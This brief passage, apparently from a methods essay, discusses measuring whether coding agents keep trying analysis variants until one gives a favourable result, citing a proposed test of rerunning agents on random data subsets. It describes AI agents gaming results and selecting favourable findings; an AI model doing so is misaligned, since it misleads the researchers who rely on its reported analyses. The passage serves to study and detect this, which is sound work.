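Fixed records can't show how rewards affect the experiments, such as whether an agent keeps trying variants until one gives a good result by chance. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by rerunning an agent on random subsets of the data and estimating how much more likely it is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable. Repeating that test under different instructions would show whether the instructions change which results an agent selects as well as how it writes about them.
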